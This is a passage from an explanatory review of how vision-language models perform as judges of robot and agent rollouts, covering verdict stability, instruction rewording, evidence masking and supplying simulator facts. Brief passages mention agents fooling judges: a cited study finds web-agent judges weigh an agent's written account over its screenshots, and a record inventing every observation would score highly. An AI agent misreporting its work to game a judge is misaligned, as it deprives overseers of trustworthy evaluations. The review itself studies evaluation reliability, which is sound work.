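Adding noise or changing the style corrected slightly more verdicts than it made wrong. Noise is unlikely to make images clearer, so these small gains are more likely due to chance or a shift in how readily the judges answered "success". Reversing the order changed about twice as many verdicts and lowered accuracy.

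If the 1,080 pairs were independent, McNemar's test would give 8.1 for reversal, well above the cut-off of 3.84, but 1.7 for noise and 0.6 for style. But all the pairs come from the same 18 groups of rollouts, so the result for reversal is weaker than it would be with independent pairs.

The totals also combine successes with failures. The number 1,080 matches ten judges, two layouts and 18 groups with three rollouts each: a success, a success with some evidence hidden, and a counterfactual failure. If reversal simply made judges more likely to answer "failure", it would add errors on the successes and remove errors on the failures. The combined counts can't distinguish this from real confusion about what happened.

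When Zhang and colleagues split the data into 180 separate comparisons, none was statistically significant after Holm's correction. This is weak evidence that the verdicts are stable. Reversal changed about four of the 18 verdicts in an average comparison, but significance required 13 changes in the same direction. McNemar's test also can't detect changes that cancel out.

A larger check covered 101 groups in ten environment configurations, with 12 comparisons on successes and counterfactual failures. Again, none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If each comparison used all 101 groups, nine changes in one direction and none in the other would have been enough for significance. A large shift in one direction is therefore less likely, but changes in opposite directions could still be common and cancel out.

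### Repeating the identical prompt

To separate the effect of a new presentation from chance variation, a tester has to send the identical prompt more than once and use how often the verdicts disagree as a baseline.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) used such a baseline for a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Ning and Li measured how often answers changed when they enlarged the collection, then subtracted how often answers differed between repeated runs on the same collection. Across 400 questions, enlarging the collection changed the meaning of answers 10.25 percentage points more often than repeating the run did. Exact-match accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On 40 questions, the meaning of the answer was stable across repeats but differed between the two collections, so randomness is unlikely to explain those changes.

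The same subtraction works for a judge. Suppose it answers "success" with probability $p$ on the original version of a rollout and $q$ on the altered one, and that separate runs are independent. Two runs on different versions disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs on the same version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

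If the judge accepts the original version with probability $p = 0.9$ and the altered version with probability $q = 0.7$, the two versions get different verdicts 34% of the time. Repeats of the same version disagree 18% of the time for the original and 42% for the altered one, which averages 30%. Only 4 of the 34 points are due to the change in presentation. The tester should also report the fall in acceptance from 90% to 70%, because the 4-point excess alone makes a substantial shift look trivial.

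The baseline needs repeated judgments of both versions, because the altered version may be harder to judge and a less certain judge varies more between runs. In this example, a tester who repeated only the original would subtract 18 points and attribute 16 to the presentation instead of 4.

Zhang and colleagues report no such repeats. They set randomness to zero where the model allowed it, but list variation in the companies' online services as a remaining threat to their results. The 9.4% for style and the 12.4% for noise are not far above the 6–9% that Sun and colleagues got from reruns alone, although the judges and settings differed.

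The reversal result is harder to explain by variation between runs. The style figure already includes that variation, so if verdicts on reversed frames vary no more between runs than verdicts on restyled ones, it accounts for at most about 9 of the 21 points. The order of the frames would account for the remaining 12 or so. This estimate is rough, because reversed frames could well make a judge less certain, and its verdicts would then vary more.

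### One storyboard or separate images

Layout was associated with much larger differences. On successful rollouts, the two layouts produced different verdicts in 35.7% of 1,620 comparisons. With separate images, 277 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 274 from right to wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. On counterfactual failures, 25.6% of verdicts differed, but 328 changed from wrong to right with separate images and only 84 from right to wrong. Accuracy on these failures rose by 15 points, with an interval of 3 to 27.

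The original 18 pairs show how much individual judges differed:

| Judge | Acceptance, one storyboard | Acceptance, separate images | Paired discrimination, one storyboard | Paired discrimination, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 59% | 0% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 72% | 36% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50% | 67% | 28% | 56% |
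| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-4o seems rarely able to tell a success from a failure when it is given one storyboard, but it ties for the best score when it is given separate images. Anyone choosing a judge from the storyboard results would have passed over GPT-4o.

Layout may not be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues note that the prompt wording, the packaging of the images and the date of the run also differed between the two conditions. A company can update the model behind an online service between runs, so even the same storyboard might have received different verdicts on the two dates. To isolate the effect of layout, a tester would send both versions several times on the same day, in random order and with the same wording.

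Average paired discrimination across all ten judges was 16% with one storyboard and 34% with separate images. Five judges scored higher with separate images, and the other five, including the three Qwen3 models at zero, scored the same both times. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it couldn't have been with so many ties. The Wilcoxon test that Zhang and colleagues used leaves out ties, and the p-value it gave, 0.063, is the smallest possible for five differences.

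Of 270 finer-grained comparisons between layouts, ten remained significant after Holm's correction. Each comparison had 18 items, so at least 14 verdicts had to change in the same direction to reach the corrected threshold in an exact McNemar test. Changes that large look more like a judge switching its default answer than misreading a few details.

Agreement between layouts averaged 0.68 across the ten judges when successes and counterfactual failures were pooled. GPT-5.4 scored 0.66 on this pooled set but 1.000 in the main results, so the measure depends heavily on which items the tester includes.

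### Framing in MiniWorld

The counts of changed verdicts for noise, style and reversal have no equivalent for framing. The clearest numbers on framing come from the 3D simulator MiniWorld. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with a neutral prompt and again with what they call an alternative framing, in versions of Task C and Task D:

| Judge | Task C, neutral | Change with alternative framing | Task D, neutral | Change with alternative framing |
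|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | −14 | 54% | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | −7 | 78% | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −16 | 50% | +5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | −11 | 50% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | −11 | 50% | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | −3 | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | +3 | 66% | −2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | −15 | 20% | +17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | +12 | 68% | −13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35% | +2 | 50% | −1 |

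The average change was −6 points in Task C and +1 in Task D, but individual changes were much larger in both directions. Kimi K2.5 had the highest Task C accuracy with the neutral prompt, but Gemini 3 Flash was ahead by six points with the alternative one.

Each change in accuracy gives the minimum share of verdicts that changed. When GPT-4o loses 16 points, at least 16% of its verdicts went from right to wrong, and the share may be higher if other verdicts went from wrong to right. Paired counts would show how many verdicts changed in each direction, but the MiniWorld results contain only overall accuracies.

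Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have the same accuracy and the same change in both tasks. This fits the earlier suspicion that these models read only text. A text-only judge can still react to a new opening sentence, which would be one of the few things that could change its verdict.

The MiniWorld tasks have 214 items in total, including those in a third task that doesn't ask for a verdict on a rollout. A change of a few points could therefore be chance, though drops of 14 to 16 points are less likely to be. Without repeats of the neutral prompt, it is uncertain how much of any change is due to the framing.

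### Better predictions and less stable verdicts

The earlier version of the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge* (ICLR 2026), drew a bolder conclusion about stability. It tested 13 models on a separate task, in which the model sees a frame and an action and picks the correct next frame from four options. Models that did better at this did not always give more stable verdicts, and for changes in frame order and appearance the relationship could be negative. The paper calls this a fragility paradox and attributes it to weaker models giving the same default verdict almost every time, while stronger ones track the state of the world in a way that small changes disrupt.

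The first half of that explanation may be enough by itself. Consider two judges that answer at random, without tracking anything in the rollout. One that answers "failure" 95% of the time gives matching verdicts on two versions of a rollout 90.5% of the time, while one that answers "success" 60% of the time gives matching verdicts 52% of the time. A negative relationship could therefore appear simply because the better predictors have weaker default answers. To show that good state tracking is fragile, a tester would have to compare judges with similar acceptance rates.

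In the later paper, ten models scored between 17.5% and 28.2% on the same kind of prediction task. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and a guesser would usually score between about 17% and 33% on 103 questions, so none of the ten was clearly better than chance. Any correlation between these scores and stability would mostly reflect luck, so the later results can't confirm the paradox. They don't refute it either, because the 13 models in the earlier version may have differed more in ability.

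Zhang and colleagues are therefore more cautious in the later paper. They still note that a stable judge may only be giving the same verdict every time, but they treat the prediction task as limited evidence about how judges reason. They also replaced or shuffled the action in the prompt, which should worsen the performance of a model that uses it, and found small improvements as well as small declines.

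### Rewording the instruction

The framing test does not change the task. People also describe the same task in different words, and robots can be very sensitive to this. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) found that a robot policy called π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". The wording changed the robot's behavior in that experiment, so a test of a judge has to keep the recording the same and change only the instruction.

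*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of rewording on 2,390 recordings of real robots. Each recording has a label for how much progress the robot made and about nine verified rewordings, 21,673 in total. Some replace words, some change the sentence structure, and others switch between describing an action and describing its goal. The vision-language models are used as reward models, which score progress, so the test covers gradual changes in the score as well as changes of verdict.

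Jeung and colleagues found that rewording alone could substantially change the progress score, and could change the judgment of the same robot behavior from failure to success or the reverse. This happened in both proprietary and open models. The instability grew as the new wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings were much more stable.

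This is stronger evidence about practical use than the framing results from the grid worlds, because it involves real recordings and the kind of variation that operators introduce without noticing. However, some of the flips depend on the cut-off for success. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop in score from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the verdict, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. Reporting the size of the score change as well as the flips avoids this problem.

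### When new wording changes the task

Even a slight difference in wording can change what counts as success. In each of these invented examples, one ending would satisfy only one of the two wordings:

| Original | Rewording | Ending that satisfies only one |
|---|---|---|
| Put the pepper in the pot | Put the vegetable in the pot | The robot puts a carrot in the pot |
| Insert the ring into the central peg | Insert the ring into the peg | The ring is on an outer peg |
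| Push the drawer shut | Make sure the drawer is closed | The drawer was closed from the start |
| Switch on the stove | Switch on the hot plate | The robot turns on a separate hot plate |

Whether the difference matters depends on the scene. The first two instructions have the same result if the pepper is the only vegetable on the table, but not if a carrot is lying next to it. Someone who checks the instructions without seeing the recording can't always tell whether the difference matters.

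The function $h_m(s)$ gives the correct verdict on trajectory $s$ under instruction $m$. Two instructions $m$ and $m'$ are fully equivalent if $h_m(s)=h_{m'}(s)$ for every possible trajectory $s$. A test on one recording only needs the two verdicts to match for that recording. If a video shows a robot putting the pepper in the pot, the correct verdict is success whether the instruction says "pepper" or "vegetable". A judge that reports success under only one of these instructions is wrong, even though the instructions aren't fully equivalent.

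In a simulator, a tester can write a success predicate for each wording and run both predicates on many rollouts to find where their results differ. For real recordings, people can label each video under each wording without seeing the other wording. If they see the two side by side and know that one is supposed to be a paraphrase, they may be too quick to give both the same label.

Reworded instructions need a stricter check when a reward model scores partial progress than when it scores only final success. Suppose a video ends with the robot holding the ring above the peg. Under "Pick up the ring and put it on the peg", the robot has completed one of two steps. Under "The ring should be on the peg", it is less clear that the robot deserves any credit. A model that scores the video differently under these two instructions may be following the wording correctly, even though both describe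 the same finished task.

Stability under rewording also has the same weakness as every other stability score, because a model that ignores the instruction will be perfectly stable. The swapped instructions in *RoboReward*, which pair a video of a success with a different task, test whether the score changes when it should. For the video of the pepper going into the pot, the score should stay the same when "put" becomes "place" and fall when "pot" becomes "shelf". The specially trained reward models that did well on ROBORMBENCH would need to pass both tests. Robometer, the reward model that Luo and colleagues studied, could barely distinguish opening the correct drawer from opening the wrong one, and a model that gives little weight to the word "middle" will appear stable when a synonym replaces it.

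Rewording can also be a deliberate part of a working system. Cui had a language model write ten to twenty rules for rephrasing instructions and applied them before the robot received each one. This raised the success rate of another policy, π0, by a relative 16–27% on tasks that had not been used to write the rules. In a system like this, the judge should still receive the person's original instruction. If the rephrasing turns "the central peg" into "the peg", a judge that sees only the new version will accept a ring on the wrong peg.

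## Removing evidence and supplying the true state

A verdict that changes with the wording or layout shows that the judge is unstable, but not what it relies on. A tester can learn more by removing something the judge might be using and checking whether the verdict changes. It is also useful to do the opposite and give the judge facts it may have failed to get from the images.

### Hiding the early frames' evidence

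Each group of rollouts in GridWM-Judge contains a success, a counterfactual failure and a third variant that Zhang and colleagues call NoCue. NoCue is the successful rollout with part of some early frames masked. The actions, simulator states and outcome are unchanged, so the correct verdict is still "success".

| Environment | What the mask hides | Most frames masked | What later frames can still show |
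|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | The key, before the agent picks it up | 5 | The door opening and the agent on the goal |
| KeyCorridor | The key that fits the door, before the agent picks it up | 5 | The agent picking up the object named in the task |
| RedBlueDoor | The red door, before the agent first operates it | 5 | The red door opening, then the blue one |
| LavaGap | The lava, before the agent crosses | 4 | The agent on the goal |
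| Memory | The object the agent has to remember | 10 | Which object the agent reached, but not which one it had to match |
| MultiRoom | Doors and the goal, before the agent enters the last room | 12 | The agent on the goal |

The pipeline never masks a frame in which the agent faces or handles the hidden object. It also checks that the mask lies over the right square by computing their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This ratio must average at least 0.70.

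In five of the six environments, masking gives a judge no good reason to change its verdict. A masked RedBlueDoor rollout still shows the red door once the agent stands in front of it, and shows both doors opening in the right order. If a judge accepts both the masked rollout and the original, it may be relying on this later evidence, or it may be ignoring the images and answering "success" every time.

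A change from "success" to "failure" is more informative, because the remaining frames are still enough to determine the outcome. Either the judge relied on early evidence it didn't need, or the mask itself caused the change.

Memory is different because, if the mask covers every frame that shows the first object, nobody can tell from the images whether the agent chose the matching one. The label is still "success" because it describes what happened in the simulator. A careful judge would answer "can't tell", but the prompt allows only two answers. A judge that accepts every masked Memory rollout therefore gets a perfect score for verdicts that the images can't support.

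Zhang and colleagues define an accuracy for NoCue rollouts but don't report it for individual judges. Rough limits for two judges can be worked out from the experiment with 98 groups in which some judges received simulator facts. The scores are consistent with 294 queries, three per group, so the experiment probably included the NoCue rollouts. With images alone, GPT-5.4 gave 215 correct verdicts out of 294. It accepted 73 of the 98 unmasked successes, and its paired results imply that it rejected between 46 and 71 of the failures. That leaves 71 to 96 correct verdicts on the NoCue rollouts, so it accepted 72% to 98% of them, compared with 74% of the unmasked successes. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted at least 66% of the NoCue rollouts and 61% of the unmasked successes.

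If this reading of the totals is right, hiding the early evidence caused almost no net loss of correct verdicts for these two judges. This is weak evidence about what they rely on, because the judge receives only selected frames from each rollout, and masking a handful of early frames may change just one or two of them.

Zhang and colleagues report only one NoCue result, which concerns layout. Switching from one storyboard to separate images changed 33.8% of verdicts on the masked NoCue rollouts, close to the 35.7% on unmasked successes.

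### Why a second mask is needed

Suppose a judge accepts 100 RedBlueDoor successes, and 14 of those verdicts change to "failure" when a mask covers the red door. The judge might have reacted to the mask as a strange patch in the picture rather than to the loss of the door. The tester should therefore also mask a piece of wall of the same size in the same frames. If that mask changes 11 verdicts, only the difference of three is evidence that the judge used the door.

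The NoCue rollouts have no such control. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which uses masks to train models that answer questions about images, shows how to build one. For each answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, it measures how much the model's support for the answer falls when a region $\Omega$ is neutralised:

$$s(\Omega)=\log P(y \mid I, q)-\log P(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

$I_{\setminus\Omega}$ is the image without the information in that region. If removing the door lowers a judge's probability of "success" from 0.90 to 0.60, $s$ is 0.41. If removing the wall lowers it to 0.85, $s$ is 0.06. The method compares the drop for the evidence region with the drops for several other regions of equal area, then divides the difference by the spread of those other drops. A drop for the evidence region therefore counts for less when the judge's answer also varies widely under other masks.

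Working with probabilities also lets a tester detect changes that don't alter the verdict. For example, if the probability of success falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the verdict is still "success".

*Evidence-RL* also avoids painting a blank patch over the picture by replacing the numerical features that the model computes for the chosen region with an average of the neighbouring features. This disturbs the rest of the input less, but the tester needs access to the model's internals. For a judge available only through a company's online service, a visible mask and a matching control are the practical choice.

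The NoCue design also lacks masked failures. Every NoCue rollout is a success, so a judge that becomes more lenient when it sees a mask would look better on NoCue. Masking the same early frames of the counterfactual failure would expose this leniency.

Testers can use masks to check a benchmark as well as a judge. If they created the failure examples by editing recordings, the judge should not be able to tell the original from the edited version when the edited object is hidden in both. If it still can, the editing probably left traces elsewhere in the recording.

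### Taking the images away

A blunter test removes the images altogether. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this with judges that pick the better of two written answers to a question about an image. Their image reliance score is the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it.

Removing the image made little difference. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 66.9% to 64.9%, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without the image. On a second benchmark, the image added 1.9 to 4.0 points.

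The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said the image didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge picked the second answer. When the same model was asked the question directly, it said the name couldn't be determined.

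Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. In 32% of the pairs on the first benchmark, people had preferred the less informative answer. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would therefore score 68% without the image, higher than any of the six judges they compared scored with it. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that people had preferred the less informative answer in half of them, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

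The image can affect a judge's verdicts even when the image reliance score is small, because verdicts that become correct with the image and verdicts that become wrong can cancel out. Zou and colleagues did find that judges relied more on the image in pairs where the more informative answer was wrong.

The same weakness can arise in training. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three collections of images, questions and paired answers. When they tested each model on new examples from the collection it was trained on, removing the images lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. Models trained and tested without images were 1.2 points less accurate than models trained and tested with them.

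One of the collections, POVID, shows how this can happen. Its bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, and those details often have little to do with the question. A model could learn to reject answers that include irrelevant details, without checking them against the image. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on new examples from POVID but as low as 47.8% on another collection, slightly worse than guessing. This gap shows how much traces of an example's construction can matter, and edited failures in robot benchmarks carry the same risk.

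Li and colleagues also used their text-only models to divide each unfamiliar collection into the examples that a text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. It had access to the images but still depended mostly on the text. A tester of robot judges could borrow this method by running a judge on the instructions alone, setting aside the attempts it gets right, and scoring the full judge on the rest.

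Neither study involved judges of trajectories, and text plays an unusually large role in comparing two written answers. But ordinary collections of robot recordings can have the same fault. Suppose half the attempts are at inserting a peg, which succeeds 10% of the time, and half are at closing a drawer, which succeeds 90% of the time. A judge that reads only the instruction can answer "failure" for every peg attempt and "success" for every drawer attempt, and its accuracy and balanced accuracy will both be 90%.

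Matched pairs prevent this because both members have the same text. A judge with a high paired score must be using something in the images, though that could still be a surface cue.

### Taking away frames and steps

Chen tested RoboJev with less of the video. The judge received only the last of the usual ten frames from the main camera, along with the last frame from any other camera.

The result is an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one success and one failure at random, and let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities of success that the judge assigns to them. Then

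$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_+>p_-)+\tfrac12 P(p_+=p_-)$$

The score is how often the judge ranks the success above the failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The score doesn't use a cut-off for "success", so a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall can still score well.

On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that the training for this task hadn't covered, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890 with the usual frames and 0.776 with only the final frame. The 263 successes and 196 failures form 51,548 success-failure pairs, and RoboJev ranked about 5,900 more of them correctly when it had the earlier frames.

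Judges given only the final frame still performed well above chance. That is reasonable for many tasks, such as putting a ring on a peg, where the final frame shows whether the ring is on the peg. For other tasks, one image isn't enough to determine the outcome, and Chen concludes that some of the earlier video is worth keeping for these.

The test doesn't show what the judge used in the earlier frames. Those frames may show that the robot picked up the right object, which is evidence. They may also show whether the arm moved smoothly or hesitantly, which is a surface cue if smooth attempts usually succeed. Removing nine frames removes both. RoboJev's training included examples with only final views, so unfamiliar input alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

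Additional frames seem to help less after the first few. The model from which Chen built RoboJev scored 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, although the prompt also changed between those two tests.

A more precise kind of removal takes out one piece of evidence and leaves everything else. *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a judge of agents that answer difficult questions about videos. The agent searches the video with tools, and the judge reads a text record of the search but doesn't see the video. For each question, people had noted how they found the answer, and a language model turned their notes into a list of three to seven pieces of evidence that a sound investigation needs. The judge marks each piece as covered, partly covered, incorrect or missing, and gives the investigation an overall score between 0 and 1.

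The researchers removed one piece of evidence from genuine records by deleting the tool calls that found it, the resulting observations and every later mention. The overall score fell by 0.41. In 73% of cases, the judge lowered its mark for exactly the piece that had been removed.

That second number is more useful. A judge might lower the overall score just because the record became shorter or less coherent, and An and colleagues report no control that deleted an equally long but irrelevant passage. A lower mark for the right item is harder to explain that way. In the other 27% of cases, the judge may have kept crediting evidence that was no longer there or inferred the missing fact from the remaining steps.

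In another test, An and colleagues wrote 50 records that confidently stated the correct answer with plausible reasoning but no observations. These scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for genuine records of the same questions, so confident writing alone wasn't enough to get a high score from this judge. They acknowledge that a record that invented every required observation would get one, because the judge has only the text and can't check it against the video.

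A judge that has the images may still not make that check. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges of web agents can give an agent's written account more weight than its screenshots.

### Can the judge read the scene?

These removal tests show that a verdict depends too little on some piece of evidence, but not why. The judge may have failed to detect the key in the image, or it may have detected the key and drawn the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the same models three smaller tests that don't require a verdict.

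In the scene-reading test, the model sees one frame and describes it in a fixed format, giving the agent's position, anything the agent is carrying, the contents of the square in front of the agent and the other visible objects. Each of the 144 answers gets a score between 0 and 1, and the main result is the share of answers that score at least 0.90.

The object-tracking test gives the model a storyboard that stops before the end. The model has to identify either the first object the agent picked up or whether the agent is still holding it, has dropped it, or has dropped it and picked it up again. Cutting off the ending prevents the model from inferring the answer from the outcome. The 325 questions come from two environments that the judging tasks don't use.

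The third test is next-frame prediction, where none of the ten models did clearly better than guessing. The wrong options are mostly other moments from the same rollout, so they look much like the right one. Hiding or replacing the action revealed little, because accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much further. A judge of a finished rollout has less need to predict, because it sees frames from before and after the important events.

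The table leaves out the three Qwen3 models, which may not have received the images. The last column repeats the results on the 18 original pairs with separate images.

| Judge | Average scene score | Scene answers lost to errors | Tracking questions right | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0% | 62% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0% | 50% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.21 | 50% | 28% | 72% |
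| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 2% | 48% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.17 | 79% | 70% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.16 | 3% | 35% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 | 56% | 27% | 53% |

The scene scores don't predict the judging scores. GPT-5.4 described single frames far better than GPT-4o and also tracked objects better, but it judged 1 of the 18 pairs correctly, while GPT-4o judged 13 correctly. GPT-5.4 did badly on those pairs because it rejected nearly every success, and its scene descriptions gave no sign of this.

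GPT-4o's results show the opposite mismatch. None of its 144 descriptions reached the 0.90 mark, even though the scoring program could read them all. Describing a state takes much more detail than reaching most verdicts. To judge a DoorKey rollout, for example, a model needs to know whether the agent reached the goal, and it can get that right while misplacing a ball in the corner.

The scores for individual parts of the description are more informative than the total. GPT-5.4 gave the agent's position correctly in 90% of frames, but the contents of the square in front in only 44%. This weakness is serious because the agent acts on the square in front of it. The model's lists of visible objects were also poor, with an average score of 0.23, where the score is the number of objects on both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number on at least one of them.

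One of the parts also gives misleadingly high scores to models that see nothing. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B got every position and every front square wrong, yet they were right 71.5% of the time about what the agent was carrying, probably because they always answered "nothing" and the agent's hands were usually empty. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 71% on the same question, so their scores are not evidence that they could see what the agent was carrying.

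### A format fault that looked like blindness

Gemini 3 Flash comes only fifth in the scene-reading column because the scoring program gave each of its unreadable answers a zero.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the output settings for Gemini 3 Flash, which made nearly all its answers readable. On the same frames, the model's average score rose from 0.168 to 0.788, and the share of frames that reached the 0.90 mark rose from 0.090 to 0.451. The new share was about four times GPT-5.4's 0.111, which had been the highest of any judge before the correction.

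In the original data, the 30 Gemini 3 Flash answers that the program could read had an average score of 0.807, so the model described scenes well when its answers were readable. Anyone who took the first result at face value would have concluded that the model could barely see the grid, and might have blamed its judging errors on that.

Other models had similar problems. Half of Kimi K2.5's answers hit the length limit, and more than half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's requests failed with a technical error. Across all ten models, 274 of the 1,440 answers (19%) scored zero because of such failures. Zhang and colleagues report a repaired run only for Gemini 3 Flash, so the low scores of Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are hard to interpret.

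Kimi K2.5's average doubles to 0.42 when the unreadable half is left out, but that half may have been the harder one.

### Giving the judge the simulator's facts

In their most direct attempt at a diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with facts. They used 98 groups from nine environment configurations and the format in which the judge first sees a successful example. The judge had to name the type of task, state the specific objective and then give its verdict on the second rollout. Each judge did this under three conditions: with images, with selected observable facts from the simulator, and with both. The facts left out the objective, the correct verdict, the reward, and whether the simulator had recorded a success or ended the episode.

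| Judge | Evidence | Successes accepted | Pairs judged correctly | 95% interval by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Images | 74.5% | 46.9% | 36.7–57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 92.9% | 76.5% | 68.4–84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Both | 91.8% | 76.5% | 68.4–84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Images | 61.2% | 60.2% | 50.0–69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Facts | 100% | 92.9% | 87.8–98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | 100% | 99.0% | 96.9–100% |

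Supplying the true state raised paired discrimination from 0.469 to 0.765 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.602 to 0.929 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of what looked like bad judgment was therefore a failure to extract the facts from the images.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had rejected too many successes when judging from images. Given the facts, it accepted all 98 successes but also seven failures. GPT-5.4 also accepted more successes when given the facts, and among the pairs whose success it accepted, the share in which it also rejected the failure rose from 63% to 82%.

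Adding the images back to the facts helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then got 97 of the 98 pairs right. It did not improve GPT-5.4's paired score.

### Errors of seeing, of inferring the goal and of judging

A judge can make three kinds of error in this experiment. Suppose the successful example shows an agent fetching a key, opening a door and stepping onto a green square. In the second rollout, the agent opens the door but stops beside the square. A judge that places the agent on the square has misperceived the rollout. One that locates the agent correctly but takes the goal to be opening the door has misidentified the goal. One that gets both right and still answers "success" has misjudged whether the agent reached the goal.

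The answers about the task and the objective help to separate these errors:

| Judge | Evidence | Task type right | Objective right | Verdict right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Images | 44.2% | 40.5% | 73.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 90.5% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Both | 85.4% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Images | 70.4% | 39.5% | 75.5% | 34.7% |
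| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Facts | 94.9% | 91.2% | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | 98.3% | 92.9% | 99.7% | 92.9% |

With images, both judges got the verdict right much more often than the objective. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 73.1% of queries but got all three answers right in only 32.0%. In 41.1% of queries, it gave the right verdict but misidentified the task or the objective. These cases made up more than half of its correct verdicts, and the same was true for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

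Many of these verdicts may have been right by chance. When the judge had the objective wrong, its verdict was right at most 69% of the time for GPT-5.4 and at most 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If two-thirds of the queries were successes, as they would be with the NoCue rollouts included, a judge could score about 67% by answering "success" every time. Some of the objectives marked wrong may also have been nearly right. A judge that wrote "reach the square" when the scoring program required "reach the green square" could have understood the task well enough.

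When given the facts, both judges stated the objective correctly in about 91% of queries, up from about 40%. They had to infer the objective from an example in both conditions, so most of their earlier mistakes about it probably began as mistakes about what the example showed. Even with the facts, they got the objective wrong in about 9% of queries. Judging errors, in which the objective was right but the task type or the verdict was wrong, were rarer, at 8.5% of queries for GPT-5.4 and 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

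These shares depend on what counts as seeing. The list of facts corrected what the judges had misseen, but it also spared them from working out which facts mattered. A judge that works from images has to find the relevant object, follow it from frame to frame and ignore everything else. A list that records that the agent picked up a blue ball also makes the goal easier to infer. Padding the list with true but irrelevant facts could help separate these effects. Another test would be to have the judge describe every frame and then judge from its own descriptions. If its verdicts improved, that would mean it had seen what it needed but had failed to combine it.

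The balance of errors can also be quite different in other tests, and some errors would remain even if the judges' perception improved. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, the verdicts of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 barely depended on the models' own reports that the gripper still held the cube. The judge that preferred the answer naming the park made a similar mistake, because it had recognized that the name wasn't visible.

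The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. GPT-5.4's paired score rose by 29.6 points, and the bootstrap interval for that gain excludes zero when resampling groups but includes zero when resampling whole environments. The facts may have helped a great deal in some of the nine environment configurations and hardly at all in others, but Zhang and colleagues give no breakdown by configuration. The improvement would very likely appear again in new layouts of the same environments, but in a different kind of task, GPT-5.4 might judge no better with all the facts than it did from the images.

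## Judging failures that were not built for a test

The grid-world pairs are much simpler than ordinary recordings, and Zhang and colleagues say that MiniGrid isn't meant to approximate open-ended tasks. Only tests on ordinary attempts can show whether a judge that does badly on their pairs would do better or worse on real video. It might do better because real video probably looks more like its training data, or worse because a gripper can hide the decisive contact and robots fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

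### FailBench's recordings and labels

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench from existing recordings and released it in September 2026. They screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, of which 12 show real robots and two come from simulators. A collection had to show robots carrying a task through to the end, include a label for each outcome, and add a robot, a kind of task or a kind of failure that the others lacked. FailBench contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded.

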